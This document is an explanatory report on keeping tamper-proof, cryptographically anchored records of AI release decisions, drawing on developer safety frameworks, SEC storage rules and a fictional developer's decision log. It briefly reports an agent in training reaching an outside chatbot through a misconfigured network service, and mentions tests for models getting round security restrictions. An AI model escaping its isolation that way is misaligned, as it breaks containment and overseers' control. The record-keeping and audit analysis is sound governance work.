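# Write-once, cryptographically anchored records of AI release decisions and their use in regulatory audit

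## Release decisions and the reasons for recording them

A release decision changes who may use an AI model, or a version of it, or refuses such a change. For each one, the developer can write a decision record covering what it decided, who decided, under which rule, on what evidence and with what limits. Auditors, regulators and courts may need these records years later, when the developer may have reasons to change them. Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or erasing a record until a set date. Anchoring makes later changes detectable. The developer computes a short fingerprint of all its records so far and, at a known time, stores it with the number of records in a place where the developer cannot alter it.

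### From research to general release

A new model usually reaches people in steps. Researchers train and test it, employees try it in their daily work, selected customers or vetted specialists may get a limited preview, and then the developer releases it to the public.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may hold back the release.

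OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment during research because it does not yet trust the model's training alone to prevent harm. When the model moves to staff use, employees work with it outside that isolation, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can follow its actions. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. Others replay recorded sessions of Codex, the company's coding agent, to measure the model's general tendencies. OpenAI then uses what staff see in real work to help decide on public release, for which it also runs further evaluations and publishes the results in a "system card". For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews the alerts that its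 monitors raised during staff use.

The three stages do not include a limited preview, but OpenAI runs access programmes with a similar effect. Through Daybreak, for cyber defence, and Rosalind, for the life sciences, it gives stronger capabilities only to defenders and researchers it has vetted. The same model can therefore be open to one group and closed to another on the same day, so recording it only as "released" is too imprecise.

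OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a September 2026 post, borrows the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and describes it as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the same rigour is hard to reach with AI models. These guidelines concern training. A safety case for a release could take the same form, but it would also have to address what millions of users might do with the model.

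### Decisions that are not approvals

An approval becomes evident when a launch follows, but outsiders may never learn of a refusal because it leaves access unchanged. A waiver lets a release go ahead without a test or control that the rules normally require. A restriction narrows access, a rollback returns users to an earlier version, and a withdrawal ends use. All of these decisions determine who may use which system, and on what conditions, as much as an approval does.

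Two recent papers propose ways to record release decisions, though neither describes what AI developers now do. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) would have organisations log approvals, waivers, go-live decisions and rollbacks as separate events alongside the model's technical history. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence-like scheme in which a release is approved, approved with conditions, or denied. A denial produces the same package of evidence and reasoning as an approval, and the issuer can later suspend or revoke a certificate.

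A pause in training is a serious safety decision, but it is a release decision only if it also takes the model away from people who were using it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service.

From here on, the example is a fictional developer that records six decisions about one model in 2028 and withdraws it two years later.

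| Date | Decision | Who may use the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2028 | Staff use approved | Employees |
| 20 April 2028 | Public release refused after a failed test | Employees |
| 11 May 2028 | One test waived | Employees |
| 12 May 2028 | Preview approved | Employees and preview users |
| 15 June 2028 | General release approved | The public |
| 9 July 2028 | An update rolled back | The public, on the earlier version |
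| 30 June 2030 | Model withdrawn | Nobody |

The developer shipped the update on 6 July 2028 without recording it, so the rollback of 9 July reverses a change that has no entry.

The model failed a test in April, and the developer set a test aside the day before it opened the preview. Someone who saw only the three approvals would miss both events and see orderly progress from staff to preview to public. The developer may have had a good reason for setting the test aside, such as a fault in it or a better replacement. An auditor in 2031 could judge that reason far better if someone had written it down on 11 May 2028 than if the people involved had to recall it.

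### What developers publish about their decisions

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's public *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs before deployment. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. The November document keeps both bodies, but according to 日本時事新聞, the advisory group "may" examine the decisions at each stage. A reader of a decision record would therefore need to know whether the group examined that particular decision.

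Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level unless it adds measures that bring the risk down. When it accepts the risk, it documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are valuable to an auditor because they set, in advance, a test for when the developer should have reconsidered its decision. OpenAI also records its risk assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report, considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and publishes a log of material changes to the framework within 30 days.

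The framework commits OpenAI to writing down why it accepted a risk, but not why it refused a release or waived a test. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only in some cases to internal use, so it might not cover the first decision in the fictional case, the approval of staff use.

Published findings differ from recorded release decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards. This shows what OpenAI believed about the model at that point. A record of the release decision would also include who then judged the new safeguards sufficient, and for which users.

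Other leading developers have published comparable rules. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision based on written reports about the model's capabilities and safeguards. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for a safety case when a model reaches a critical level of capability for misuse, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. Both companies have since revised these documents.

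None of this is anchoring. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not mention write-once storage or depositing hashes with an outside party, and the Anthropic and Google versions described above do not commit to either. A developer could anchor its release records without announcing it, so it is unclear whether any of these developers does.

### Why the decision needs a record at the time

When something goes wrong, it is often hard to establish basic facts about a model's release from ordinary working files. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot advises a customer to take an unsuitable mortgage, with the complaint arriving months later. Investigators need to know which version of the model was answering customers that day, who had approved it, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix in between. This information is scattered across experiment-tracking tools, software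 build logs, configuration files and email threads. Model cards, the short public descriptions that accompany many models, are not enough because they describe a model at one moment and usually omit who approved a change and why.

The paper illustrates the problem with invented scenarios and does not measure how common it is. It focuses mostly on firms that adapt and deploy language models, not on the few companies that build the largest ones. The difficulty should still carry over to release decisions at a frontier developer, which also ships many versions and makes its decisions through committees, meetings and messages. The paper's small working prototype includes a command-line tool that staff use to record an approval, a waiver or a formal statement of compliance in the same log as the training events. The prototype shows that such records are technically easy to make, but not whether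 people under pressure to ship would make them.

One dispute at OpenAI was about whether a safety board had approved features of GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes a book excerpt by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insider accounts. In Hagey's account, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new features in late 2022, before the release of GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a similar account from Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for *The New Yorker*. Farrow says Toner asked for the documentation and found that the most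 controversial features had not been approved.

The two versions agree on the main point, but both are secondhand. Toner has also said publicly that Altman withheld information from the directors and misrepresented events to them (Fortune, 2024). According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after she left, countered that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had rejected the idea that safety concerns made it necessary to replace Altman. That finding concerns the grounds for removing him in November 2023 and does not establish how many features the joint body had approved.

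A record made at the time, with a separate entry for each feature, would have shown how many features were approved. It would also have given the date and any conditions of each approval, so the directors could have compared it with what Altman told them. It could not have shown what he said to them, which would require minutes of their own meeting, or whether he misspoke, misunderstood or meant to mislead. If the log held an approval for only one of the three features, the missing entries would be evidence against him only if the joint body reliably recorded every approval it gave.

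Nobody in these accounts alleges that someone altered a document. If Farrow's version is right, ordinary paperwork was enough for Toner once she asked for it. The episode is therefore a good argument for keeping records and letting directors read them, but a weaker one for cryptography. The case for cryptography rests on a harder situation, in which someone outside the company must rely, years later, on files that an interested party has held all along.

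A second episode comes closer to a disputed waiver. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe him (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). If the rules had required the lawyers to sign any such clearance, Murati could have asked to see the signed record instead of relying on Altman's account.

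### Terms for the technical parts

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data that a computer can produce from a document of any length. Nobody can feasibly find a different document with the same hash. If someone edits the fictional record of 20 April 2028 so that "refused" becomes "approved", the hash changes, and anyone who kept the original hash can tell that the text has changed. They do not need to have kept the document, which matters when it is confidential.

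A *digital signature* is a value computed from a document using the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used to sign exactly that text. A valid signature on the waiver of 11 May would show whose key was used to sign it, but not that the reasons in it were true or that it was signed on 11 May, since a person can type any date into a document before signing it.

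An *append-only log* is an ordered list of records. The keeper may add entries, but nobody may change or remove them. If the developer finds a mistake in the entry for 15 June, it adds a correction as a new entry, and the mistake stays visible above it.

A *retention period* is the time for which a law or policy requires someone to keep a record, counted from a stated event. The choice of event can matter as much as the number of years. Suppose a rule sets a five-year period, and the developer approves staff use of a model and records the decision on 2 March 2028. If the period starts when the developer writes the record, the developer may delete it on 2 March 2033. If the period starts when the developer withdraws the model, on 30 June 2030, the developer must keep the record until 30 June 2035, a date nobody can know when the record is written.

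## What a single decision record must contain

A developer may have to keep a decision record into the mid-2030s, so most of its readers will have taken no part in the decision. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) asks what such readers need from it. His examples are a disputed label in a dataset, an image cleared for an advertising campaign and a change in a clinical-trial registry, but the problem he describes applies to AI model releases too. Organisations tend to keep the evidence and the outcome but not a record of how one led to the other. Later readers then read too much into the outcome, taking "released" to mean "cleared for any use".

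### Four uses and ten questions

Brandes calls a record *sufficient* if it describes the decision truthfully and meets four needs of a reader who has only the record and the material it refers to. The reader must be able to explain why the decision came out as it did, bound it (see how far anyone may rely on it), re-derive it or see exactly why nobody can, and challenge it.

To serve these uses, a record must answer ten questions. Brandes justifies each question with a removal test, which identifies the use that fails when a record answers only the other nine. The table applies the removal test to the decision of 20 April 2028, when a five-member panel refused to release the fictional model to the public because it had given too many harmful answers in a test.

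| Question | Uses that need it | What a reader of the April record would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone propose, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Whether the panel refused a public release or only a preview |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound | That the result was close and the panel split |
| On what material did they decide? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Which test runs the panel saw |
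| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Whether these people had the authority to refuse |
| Under which rule, and how did they apply it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Why a measured rate below the limit still failed |
| What was the result, where does it hold and for how long? | All four | Whether employees could go on using the model |
| What does the result not establish? | Bound | That the refusal does not condemn staff use |
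| What must stay true for the result to hold? | Bound, challenge | That a new version of the test would reopen the matter |
| Can anyone repeat the decision, and which parts not? | Re-derive | Which part was arithmetic and which was judgment |
| Where, and on what grounds, can anyone challenge it? | Challenge | Where the product team could appeal |

The removal test gives a reason to keep each of the ten questions, but Brandes concedes that it does not prove ten are enough. He also framed the questions with his own earlier record format in mind. Nobody has yet tested whether readers understand or challenge a decision better with such a record than with a conventional one.

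For a release decision, the most useful thing to record may be what the result does not establish. If the record of the 12 May preview approval states that it is not a judgment on public release, nobody can cite it in June as one.

Brandes would accept an ordinary log entry where an agreed rule decides a matter automatically. That exemption is risky for AI models because an update that passes every automatic test still changes what the public uses. An auditor will want to know which version of the rule allowed it.

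### The refusal of 20 April as a full record

Written out in full, the fictional record might look like this, with the hashes shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Product team, 17 April 2028: release the model to the public |
| Model | Weights, hash 9f3a…c21e; safety filter B, hash 41d7…08b6 |
| Why it needed a decision | On the latest run the measured rate was under 1% but the upper confidence limit was over it. The product lead argued that the measured rate should count |
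| Test | Harmful-request test, version 3.2: 2,000 prompts, automatic grader version 1.4 |
| Run of 9 April, filter A | Server fault after 640 prompts; 7 harmful answers; no verdict |
| Run of 11 April, filter A | 26 harmful answers in 2,000 (1.30%); upper limit 1.80%; failed |
| Run of 16 April, filter B | 15 harmful answers in 2,000 (0.75%); upper limit 1.15%; failed |
| Rule and threshold | Release policy 2.1: the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful answers must be below 1% |
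| Decider | Release panel, by four votes to one; chair's signature attached |
| Dissent | One member favoured a preview for 500 vetted users, because filter B had nearly halved the rate |
| Result and scope | Public release refused for these weights with filter B. Employees keep the access they have had since 2 March |
| Not established | That the model is too dangerous for staff use, or that it would fail with a stronger filter |
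| Depends on | Policy 2.1 and test version 3.2 staying in force |
| Expiry | The panel must review the matter by 20 July 2028. The refusal stands until it decides again |
| Repeatable parts | The limits, from the counts; the grading, from the stored answers (hash c07b…5e19). Not the choice between a refusal and a preview |
| Challenge | Product team: to the panel, with a new test run. Any employee: written objection to the board's safety committee |
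| Times | Decision: 20 April 2028, 15:10 UTC. Record: 20 April 2028, 16:25 UTC |

The upper confidence limit accounts for chance variation in a sample of 2,000 prompts. It is about 1.15%, the true rate of harmful answers at which a run would produce 15 or fewer only 5% of the time. An auditor can check this figure with any statistics package.

The record includes the failed and broken runs because repeating a test makes a lucky pass more likely. If the true rate is exactly 1%, a single run passes by luck at most 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of twenty independent runs passes can be as high as 64%. Recording only the passing run would make the result look much stronger than it was.

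An approval can lapse on its expiry date. If a refusal lapsed in the same way, the model could be released to the public without a decision, so the expiry date in this record triggers a review, and access stays closed during that review. The waiver of 11 May should cite this record and name the test it waives, so that anyone who starts from the May approval will find the April failure.

### What other proposals would record

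Ojewale and colleagues want the log to include the final decision on release readiness, including who authorised the release, for what scope, and with what conditions or waivers. They would also log the evaluation results, what the tests covered, and the limitations the developer knew of at sign-off. Each record of a human decision includes an owner, a rationale, the identifiers of the model or deployment it covers, any constraints such as permitted countries or user groups, and references to supporting documents.

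That covers most of Brandes's questions, but not why the matter was unsettled, whether anyone can repeat the decision or where to challenge it. The scheme has entry types for approvals, waivers and statements of compliance but none for refusals, so the April decision would need a new type.

Saparning puts more weight on the evidence behind a decision, which it collects in an *evidence bundle*. The bundle holds documents such as system cards, monitoring plans, reports on where the data came from, and findings from testers who tried to make the model misbehave. Each document has its own hash and timestamp, and another hash covers the whole bundle, which identifies exactly what evidence the decision rested on. Before any scoring, software checks that every required kind of document is present. If one is missing, the case is denied or goes to a person for review.

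The finished "audit package" adds the policy version, a deployment description, the test results, five scores and the decision. An approval also produces a certificate with an expiry date. Saparning's list does not include dissent, what an approval does not establish, or a route of appeal.

The five scores show why a record should explain how the decision-makers applied a rule. The scores run from 0 to 100 and cover risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and a release needs every score to reach its threshold. Saparning defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, but the rule makes sense only if a high risk score means low risk. Someone who later finds a bare "risk: 80" could read it either way.

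Neither proposal includes the options that decision-makers rejected. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) includes them in records of how software chooses a way to carry out an AI agent's task. An auditor could answer all six of Chernov's audit questions from these records, but only two from an ordinary log of accepted and rejected requests. These scores are weak evidence about release panels, because Chernov chose the questions and software made the decisions by automatically applying policy to requests. A release record should still briefly note rejected options. The April record shows that one member proposed a preview and the others declined, which is relevant to the preview that the developer approved three weeks later.

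### Recomputing a statistical verdict

An auditor can recompute the April result from two numbers, 15 and 2,000. Updates are often harder to check, because developers watch results come in from live traffic and stop when they judge the evidence sufficient. An ordinary confidence interval loses its coverage guarantee when the stopping point depends on the data in this way. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) addresses this problem with DISCERN, which tests whether a new version of a model is worse than the one it would replace.

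Both versions process the same live inputs. When they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs don't contribute to the difference between their error rates. If Δ is the new version's error rate minus the old one's, and ρ is the share of inputs on which they disagree, then |Δ| ≤ ρ. If the developer can show with enough confidence that ρ is below a chosen tolerance ε, say 1%, the update is safe within that tolerance and nobody has to check the answers.

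Otherwise people check a random sample of the disagreements. If each disagreement has a one-in-four chance of being checked, a checked case counts as +4 when only the new version is wrong and −4 when only the old version is wrong. Every other input counts as 0. Since each checked case represents four disagreements, the average of these values estimates Δ. DISCERN puts a confidence interval around the running average, at 95% for example, that holds at all times simultaneously, so the developer may stop at any point. The verdict is "safe" once the upper end of the interval falls below ε, and "regression" once the lower end rises above zero.

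When a release decision rests on a sequential test, its record must contain the tolerance, the confidence level, the final intervals, the stopping time, the number of cases checked, the method for selecting them, and separate results for parts of the traffic, such as languages or regions. It must also cite the stored sequence of +4, −4 and 0 values, because a third party needs it to recompute the interval step by step and confirm when it crossed the tolerance.

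In Balachandran's main test, the interval failed to contain the true difference in one of 4,290 replayed audits. DISCERN detected 651 of the 660 cases in which the update had made the model worse by at least two percentage points, and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities. Most of the models were small classifiers. The language models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and did classification tasks. The guarantee does not extend to open-ended chat whose quality a judge must score.

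This evidence applies directly to release decisions, but only those that replace one version with another, like the fictional update of 6 July, because a first release has no earlier version to compare. Recomputation also checks only the arithmetic, not the labels behind it. If staff chose cases to check because users had already complained about them, the estimate would be biased however carefully an auditor repeated the calculation.

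### Conformance, adequacy, fidelity and merits

Brandes separates four easily confused properties of a decision record. *Conformance* means that the required fields are present and filled in and the dates are consistent, which a program can check without understanding the decision. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough for the four uses, which a reader has to judge. *Fidelity* means that the people named in the record did make the decision, on the evidence, under the rule and at the time stated. *Merits* concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity but not a correct decision. Brandes notes that European Union law draws a similar line by treating missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, whatever the quality of the decision.

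If the panel's secretary had filled every field of the April record but given "safety concerns" as the reason and "contact the responsible team" as the route of challenge, the record would conform but be useless. If it had all the detail in the table but omitted the 11 April run and gave the vote as five to nil, it would be adequate but false. If the panel had approved the release and truthfully recorded that it had compared the measured 0.75% with the 1% limit, the record would be sufficient but the decision would be wrong, because policy 2.1 uses the upper confidence limit. An auditor could find that mistake by applying the recorded rule to the recorded counts.

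Brandes tested how much automatic checks catch. His record format comes with a schema, a file that software uses to test whether a record has the right fields of the right types. He made 164 defective copies of three invented records, each copy with one fault. Schema validation rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. Those copies had an emptied answer, a deleted field that the subject area needs, or a broken link between fields, such as a record dated ninety days after the decision. Schema validation also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Three further checks caught the other 113 faults.

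These counts cannot be generalized to real records, because Brandes wrote the schema, the records, the faults and the checks, and chose how many faults of each type to include. Two other results are more informative. All five example records he distributed with the format passed every check, although they were template text that gave the same route of challenge for a dispute over a label as for the admission of a piece of software. A record in which he changed a dissenting vote to agreement also passed every check. Both problems would affect release records too, since they do not depend on the subject of the decision.

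Brandes also examined real records, the statements of reasons that online platforms submit to a public database under the EU's Digital Services Act when they remove or restrict content. His 25 statements came from 25 platforms, and 23 were from one day in November 2026. Every statement identified the platform that decided and the restriction it imposed, but 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, although the form has a field for this. Under a stricter reading, which Brandes adopted during coding, 24 lacked such an explanation.

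The form has no field for four of the ten questions: why the matter was unsettled, what the result depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision, and how to challenge it. Only two statements mentioned any of these in free text. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, with no independent coder. The database also holds only the public version of each statement, and Brandes did not examine the notices in which platforms must by law tell affected users how to seek redress. The rates do not apply to AI releases, because platforms have filed more than 4.7 billion of these statements, while a frontier developer makes far fewer decisions and gives each more attention. The cause probably does apply, because someone who has to fill in a field before a launch can go ahead will put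 something in it.

### Reasons written afterwards

The April record includes the time of writing because people who know how a decision turned out can find better reasons for it. US courts have a rule against government agencies defending a decision with reasons they add later. The Supreme Court applied it in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In September 2017 the department's acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had entered the country as children, on the grounds that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after courts had found flaws in that explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, added policy reasons, which the Supreme Court refused to consider.

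An agency may later expand on the reasons it gave when it acted, but to rely on new ones it must make a new decision and follow the required procedure. The majority rejected Justice Kavanaugh's argument that this rule restrains only what lawyers may argue in court, replying that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". Late reasons may be only a convenient position for a lawsuit, and they force people challenging a decision to respond to reasons that keep changing.

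The rule binds agencies, not companies. A late explanation of a release decision could be honest, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation and so should give it less weight. Suppose the record of the 11 May waiver gives no reason, and the developer first mentions faulty test prompts after an incident in 2031. An auditor then has only the developer's word that this was the reason. If the record had given faulty prompts as the reason, the developer could fairly explain in 2031 which ones were faulty.

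One of Brandes's checks flags any record made more than 24 hours after the decision. The check relies on dates that the record's writer can invent, so the developer should also anchor the record the same day.

### False and flattering records

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems about the effects of record-keeping. Fifty-eight agreed that it had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive. Some described colleagues who became more careful and took documentation more seriously. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people making mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit.

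Chappidi and colleagues recruited their respondents through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants. The respondents worked with systems for tasks such as hiring, purchasing and logistics, and most had no more than five years' experience. The survey therefore cannot show how often senior staff at an AI developer would slant a release record. Brandes cites it for respondents who described colleagues falsifying records, but Chappidi and colleagues present most such conduct as something employees might do. The story about the audit is the clearest actual case they quote.

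Write-once storage would have prevented the trick in that story, but it cannot correct a record that was flattering from the start, such as one that describes a dissent as "some discussion" or a failed run as a "preliminary test". Permanence may even encourage such records, because people may not write down their doubts if they expect an auditor to read them years later. A developer can reduce the problem by letting dissenters write and sign their own entries, so that the chair's summary is not the only account of the disagreement.

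An auditor who reads only the decision record cannot tell a true record from a false one of the same form. To expose the false one, the auditor needs evidence that the decider did not write and cannot control. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) builds this into its method. It proposes that, before anyone checks a claim, the parties fix the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim is then judged supported, contradicted or, when a required record is missing, undecidable. The paper is about the actions of AI agents, such as whether a person approves every email that an agent sends outside the company, but its point about who writes the records applies equally to a release panel.

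In the April case, the test platform's log would list all three runs, including any that a flattering record left out, provided the panel could not edit the log. A cloud provider's bills might show heavy computing on 11 April. The dissenting member could confirm the vote, and any outside testers could compare their copy of the results with the one the panel cited. An auditor could also hash the stored model and rerun the test, though this would show how the model behaves, not what the panel knew at the time. If the developer has deleted the platform's log and nobody else kept a copy, the auditor may be unable to determine whether the panel saw every run, and should report that and name the missing log. These checks all require a decision record to compare against, so a decision that left none calls for a different search.

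## Write-once storage and what it guarantees

Write-once storage, also called WORM ("write once, read many"), blocks changes and deletions only from when a record enters the store until its retention period ends. In the fictional case, the panel refused the public release at 15:10 on 20 April 2028, and the record is dated 16:25. Anyone with access to the draft could have changed it between those times, and the storage would then have preserved the altered version for years.

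### How it differs from other protections

Suppose that in 2029 an executive wants to change the April refusal to an approval. Passwords and permissions limit who can edit the file, but an administrator can still edit it or give someone else permission. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sets record-keeping rules for stockbrokers, decided in 2003 that such controls are not write-once storage, because they only reduce the risk that someone will overwrite a record. The SEC's examples include passwords and approval policies, as quoted in a press release from the storage manufacturer EMC (2003).

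Append-only software has no command for changing an entry, but whoever controls the underlying database may still be able to change it. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for the actions of AI agents. Database triggers, small programs that block changes to stored entries, keep its signing log append-only, but a database administrator can normally switch them off. A log of release decisions that relied on triggers would have the same weakness.

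A backup protects against loss, since the developer can restore the April record from the second copy if a disk fails. But if the executive has altered the record, the next routine backup may replace the good copy with the altered one.

A hash makes the April record tamper-evident, so it would expose the edit, but nobody could recover the word "refused" from the hash. Write-once storage would have blocked the edit and kept the original text. But storage alone doesn't prove to an outsider that the lock was on the whole time, which is one reason to use anchors as well.

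### From optical discs to cloud locks

A recordable CD is write-once because the laser marks its material permanently and the drive cannot record over the same spot. Someone can still destroy the disc or replace it with an altered copy. US brokers that use optical discs must therefore give each one a serial number and date the retention period of its contents. The SEC (2022) explains that this distinguishes one disc from another and ties the records to a particular disc.

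Newer systems use ordinary rewritable disks and rely on a control layer to reject changes. In 2003 the SEC accepted systems that block changes through integrated hardware and software, and reasoned that the protection may end when the retention period does. In 2019 it also accepted systems that block changes through software alone.

Cloud companies now sell such locks as a standard feature. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder supports the locks from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, attaches a "retain until" date to each stored file and offers two modes. Users can also place a legal hold, which has no end date and is meant for records that may be needed in a lawsuit or investigation.

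| Lock | When it ends | Who can lift it early |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | On the set date | Users with a special permission |
| Compliance mode | On the set date, which users can postpone but not bring forward | Nobody, as long as the account exists |
| Legal hold | When someone removes it | Users with permission to manage holds |

Governance mode protects against accidents and staff without the special permission, but only compliance mode would stop the executive in 2029 if the company's administrators were willing to help.

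A file can have both a retention date and a hold, and the store blocks deletion until the date has passed and the hold has been lifted. After that, the store keeps the file unless someone deletes it or the developer has set up automatic deletion. Neither lock stops someone from uploading a second file under the same name. The store keeps the old version, but a person who opens the file by name sees the new one, so an auditor should ask for every version.

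The retention date is hard to choose when the period starts with an event that has not happened yet, such as the model's withdrawal. If the period is five years, the developer could lock the record of 2 March 2028 until 2 March 2033 and, if it withdraws the model on 30 June 2030, extend the lock to 30 June 2035. If nobody extends it, the record becomes erasable more than two years too early. A legal hold would avoid having to guess a date, but anyone with permission to remove holds could then make the record erasable. The developer could also lock everything for twenty years, but that would keep people's names long after anyone needs them.

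### Who must still be trusted

A lock in the cloud is software that the storage operator runs, so it is only as reliable as the operator. An outside operator has little reason to help an AI developer alter its records. But some developers belong to companies that run their own clouds. If Google DeepMind kept its release records in Google's cloud, the guarantee that nobody can override the lock would apply only to people outside Google. Such a developer could use a competitor's storage or keep a second copy elsewhere.

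The customer's own staff choose the lock's mode, its retention dates and the folders it covers. On Amazon's service, a default retention setting applies only to files added after someone turns it on, so older files stay unlocked until someone locks them separately. Whoever controls the account can also close it, which is the only way a customer can destroy files in compliance mode before their retention date.

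Encryption also requires trust in whoever holds the key. The storage lock protects the encrypted files but not the key, so if the developer destroys the key, the files survive in full but nobody can read them. A developer that wanted to suppress the April refusal could destroy the key and claim to have lost it. To prevent this, an outside party needs a copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the record.

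The SEC deals with part of this problem by normally requiring a company that stores a broker's records to promise to let the SEC examine them and to hand over copies. Cloud companies objected that they could not promise this because their customers control access. Since 2022 they may instead promise to help the SEC reach the records as far as they can, and not to impede it. This option is open only if the broker can reach its records without the operator's help, which excludes, for example, records that the operator must first decrypt. An AI developer could put a similar promise into its storage contract, which would secure access to the records but not prove that they are unaltered.

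### The SEC's rule on electronic records

Rule 17a-4 sets out which records US broker-dealers must preserve and for how long, and paragraph (f) covers electronic storage. The rule does not apply to AI developers, but it shows how a regulator turned the idea of an unalterable record into a testable requirement.

The SEC's *Reporting Requirements for Brokers or Dealers* (1997) let firms keep required records electronically if, among other conditions, they used a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC meant the rule to be neutral about technology, but wrote it with optical discs in mind. In a 2017 petition, trade associations complained that firms ran costly write-once systems only to satisfy the rule. The firms' business systems changed with every transaction, while the write-once copy was a snapshot that was hard to search. The SEC conceded that its staff seldom asked for the write-once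 copy unless they suspected alteration.

The SEC responded in 2022 by adding an alternative, which broker-dealers could use from 2023. The current rule, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), lets a firm keep records either "exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format" or with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The audit trail must include every change and deletion, when it happened, who made it if a person did, and anything else needed to recreate the original record.

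If the fictional developer followed the second option, the executive could change "refused" to "approved" in 2029, but the system would have to keep the original word, the time of the edit and the editor's identity. The audit trail covers only final records. The SEC dropped a proposed requirement to preserve "interim iterations" after firms asked when the trail had to begin. A similar rule for release decisions would need to define when a record becomes final, perhaps when the chair signs it. Otherwise a developer could rewrite a refusal for weeks and call every earlier version a draft.

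#### The disagreement over principles

The petitioners had wanted a looser rule. They pointed to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets and had relaxed its own rule in 2017. The CFTC's standard, as the SEC quotes it, calls for "appropriate systems and controls that ensure the authenticity and reliability of regulatory records". One industry group argued that the audit-trail option still dictated particular technology and would hold back innovation.

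The SEC answered that both of its options set "a specific and testable outcome". An examiner can change or delete a trial record and check whether the system can produce the original. Under the CFTC's wording, the examiner and the firm would have to argue about whether the controls were appropriate. The SEC also doubted that the looser wording added anything, since firms already had to be able to produce their records throughout the retention period. Its own rule leaves room for innovation because it specifies what a system must be able to recover and lets the firm choose the method.

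The SEC's argument is convincing for ordinary use. A trial edit shows that the system recovers the original when someone edits a record through the normal interface, but it cannot rule out that an administrator could change both the record and its audit trail. The SEC says it designed the audit-trail option to protect records as well as write-once storage does, but this holds against a determined insider only if the insider cannot change the trail.

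There is also less reason to choose an audit trail for release decisions. Brokers wanted one because they handle huge volumes of data that change all day, and a second system was expensive. An AI developer makes few release decisions by comparison and has no business reason to change a finished decision record, and locking a few hundred small files a year costs very little.

#### Checking that the record arrived

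Whichever option a firm chooses, its system must automatically check the "completeness and accuracy" of its processes for storing and keeping records. The SEC wants the system to capture each original record fully and correctly when someone adds it. In the fictional case, software could compute the hash of the April record before uploading it, then read the stored file back, hash it and compare the two hashes. They would differ if the file had lost its last page during the upload.

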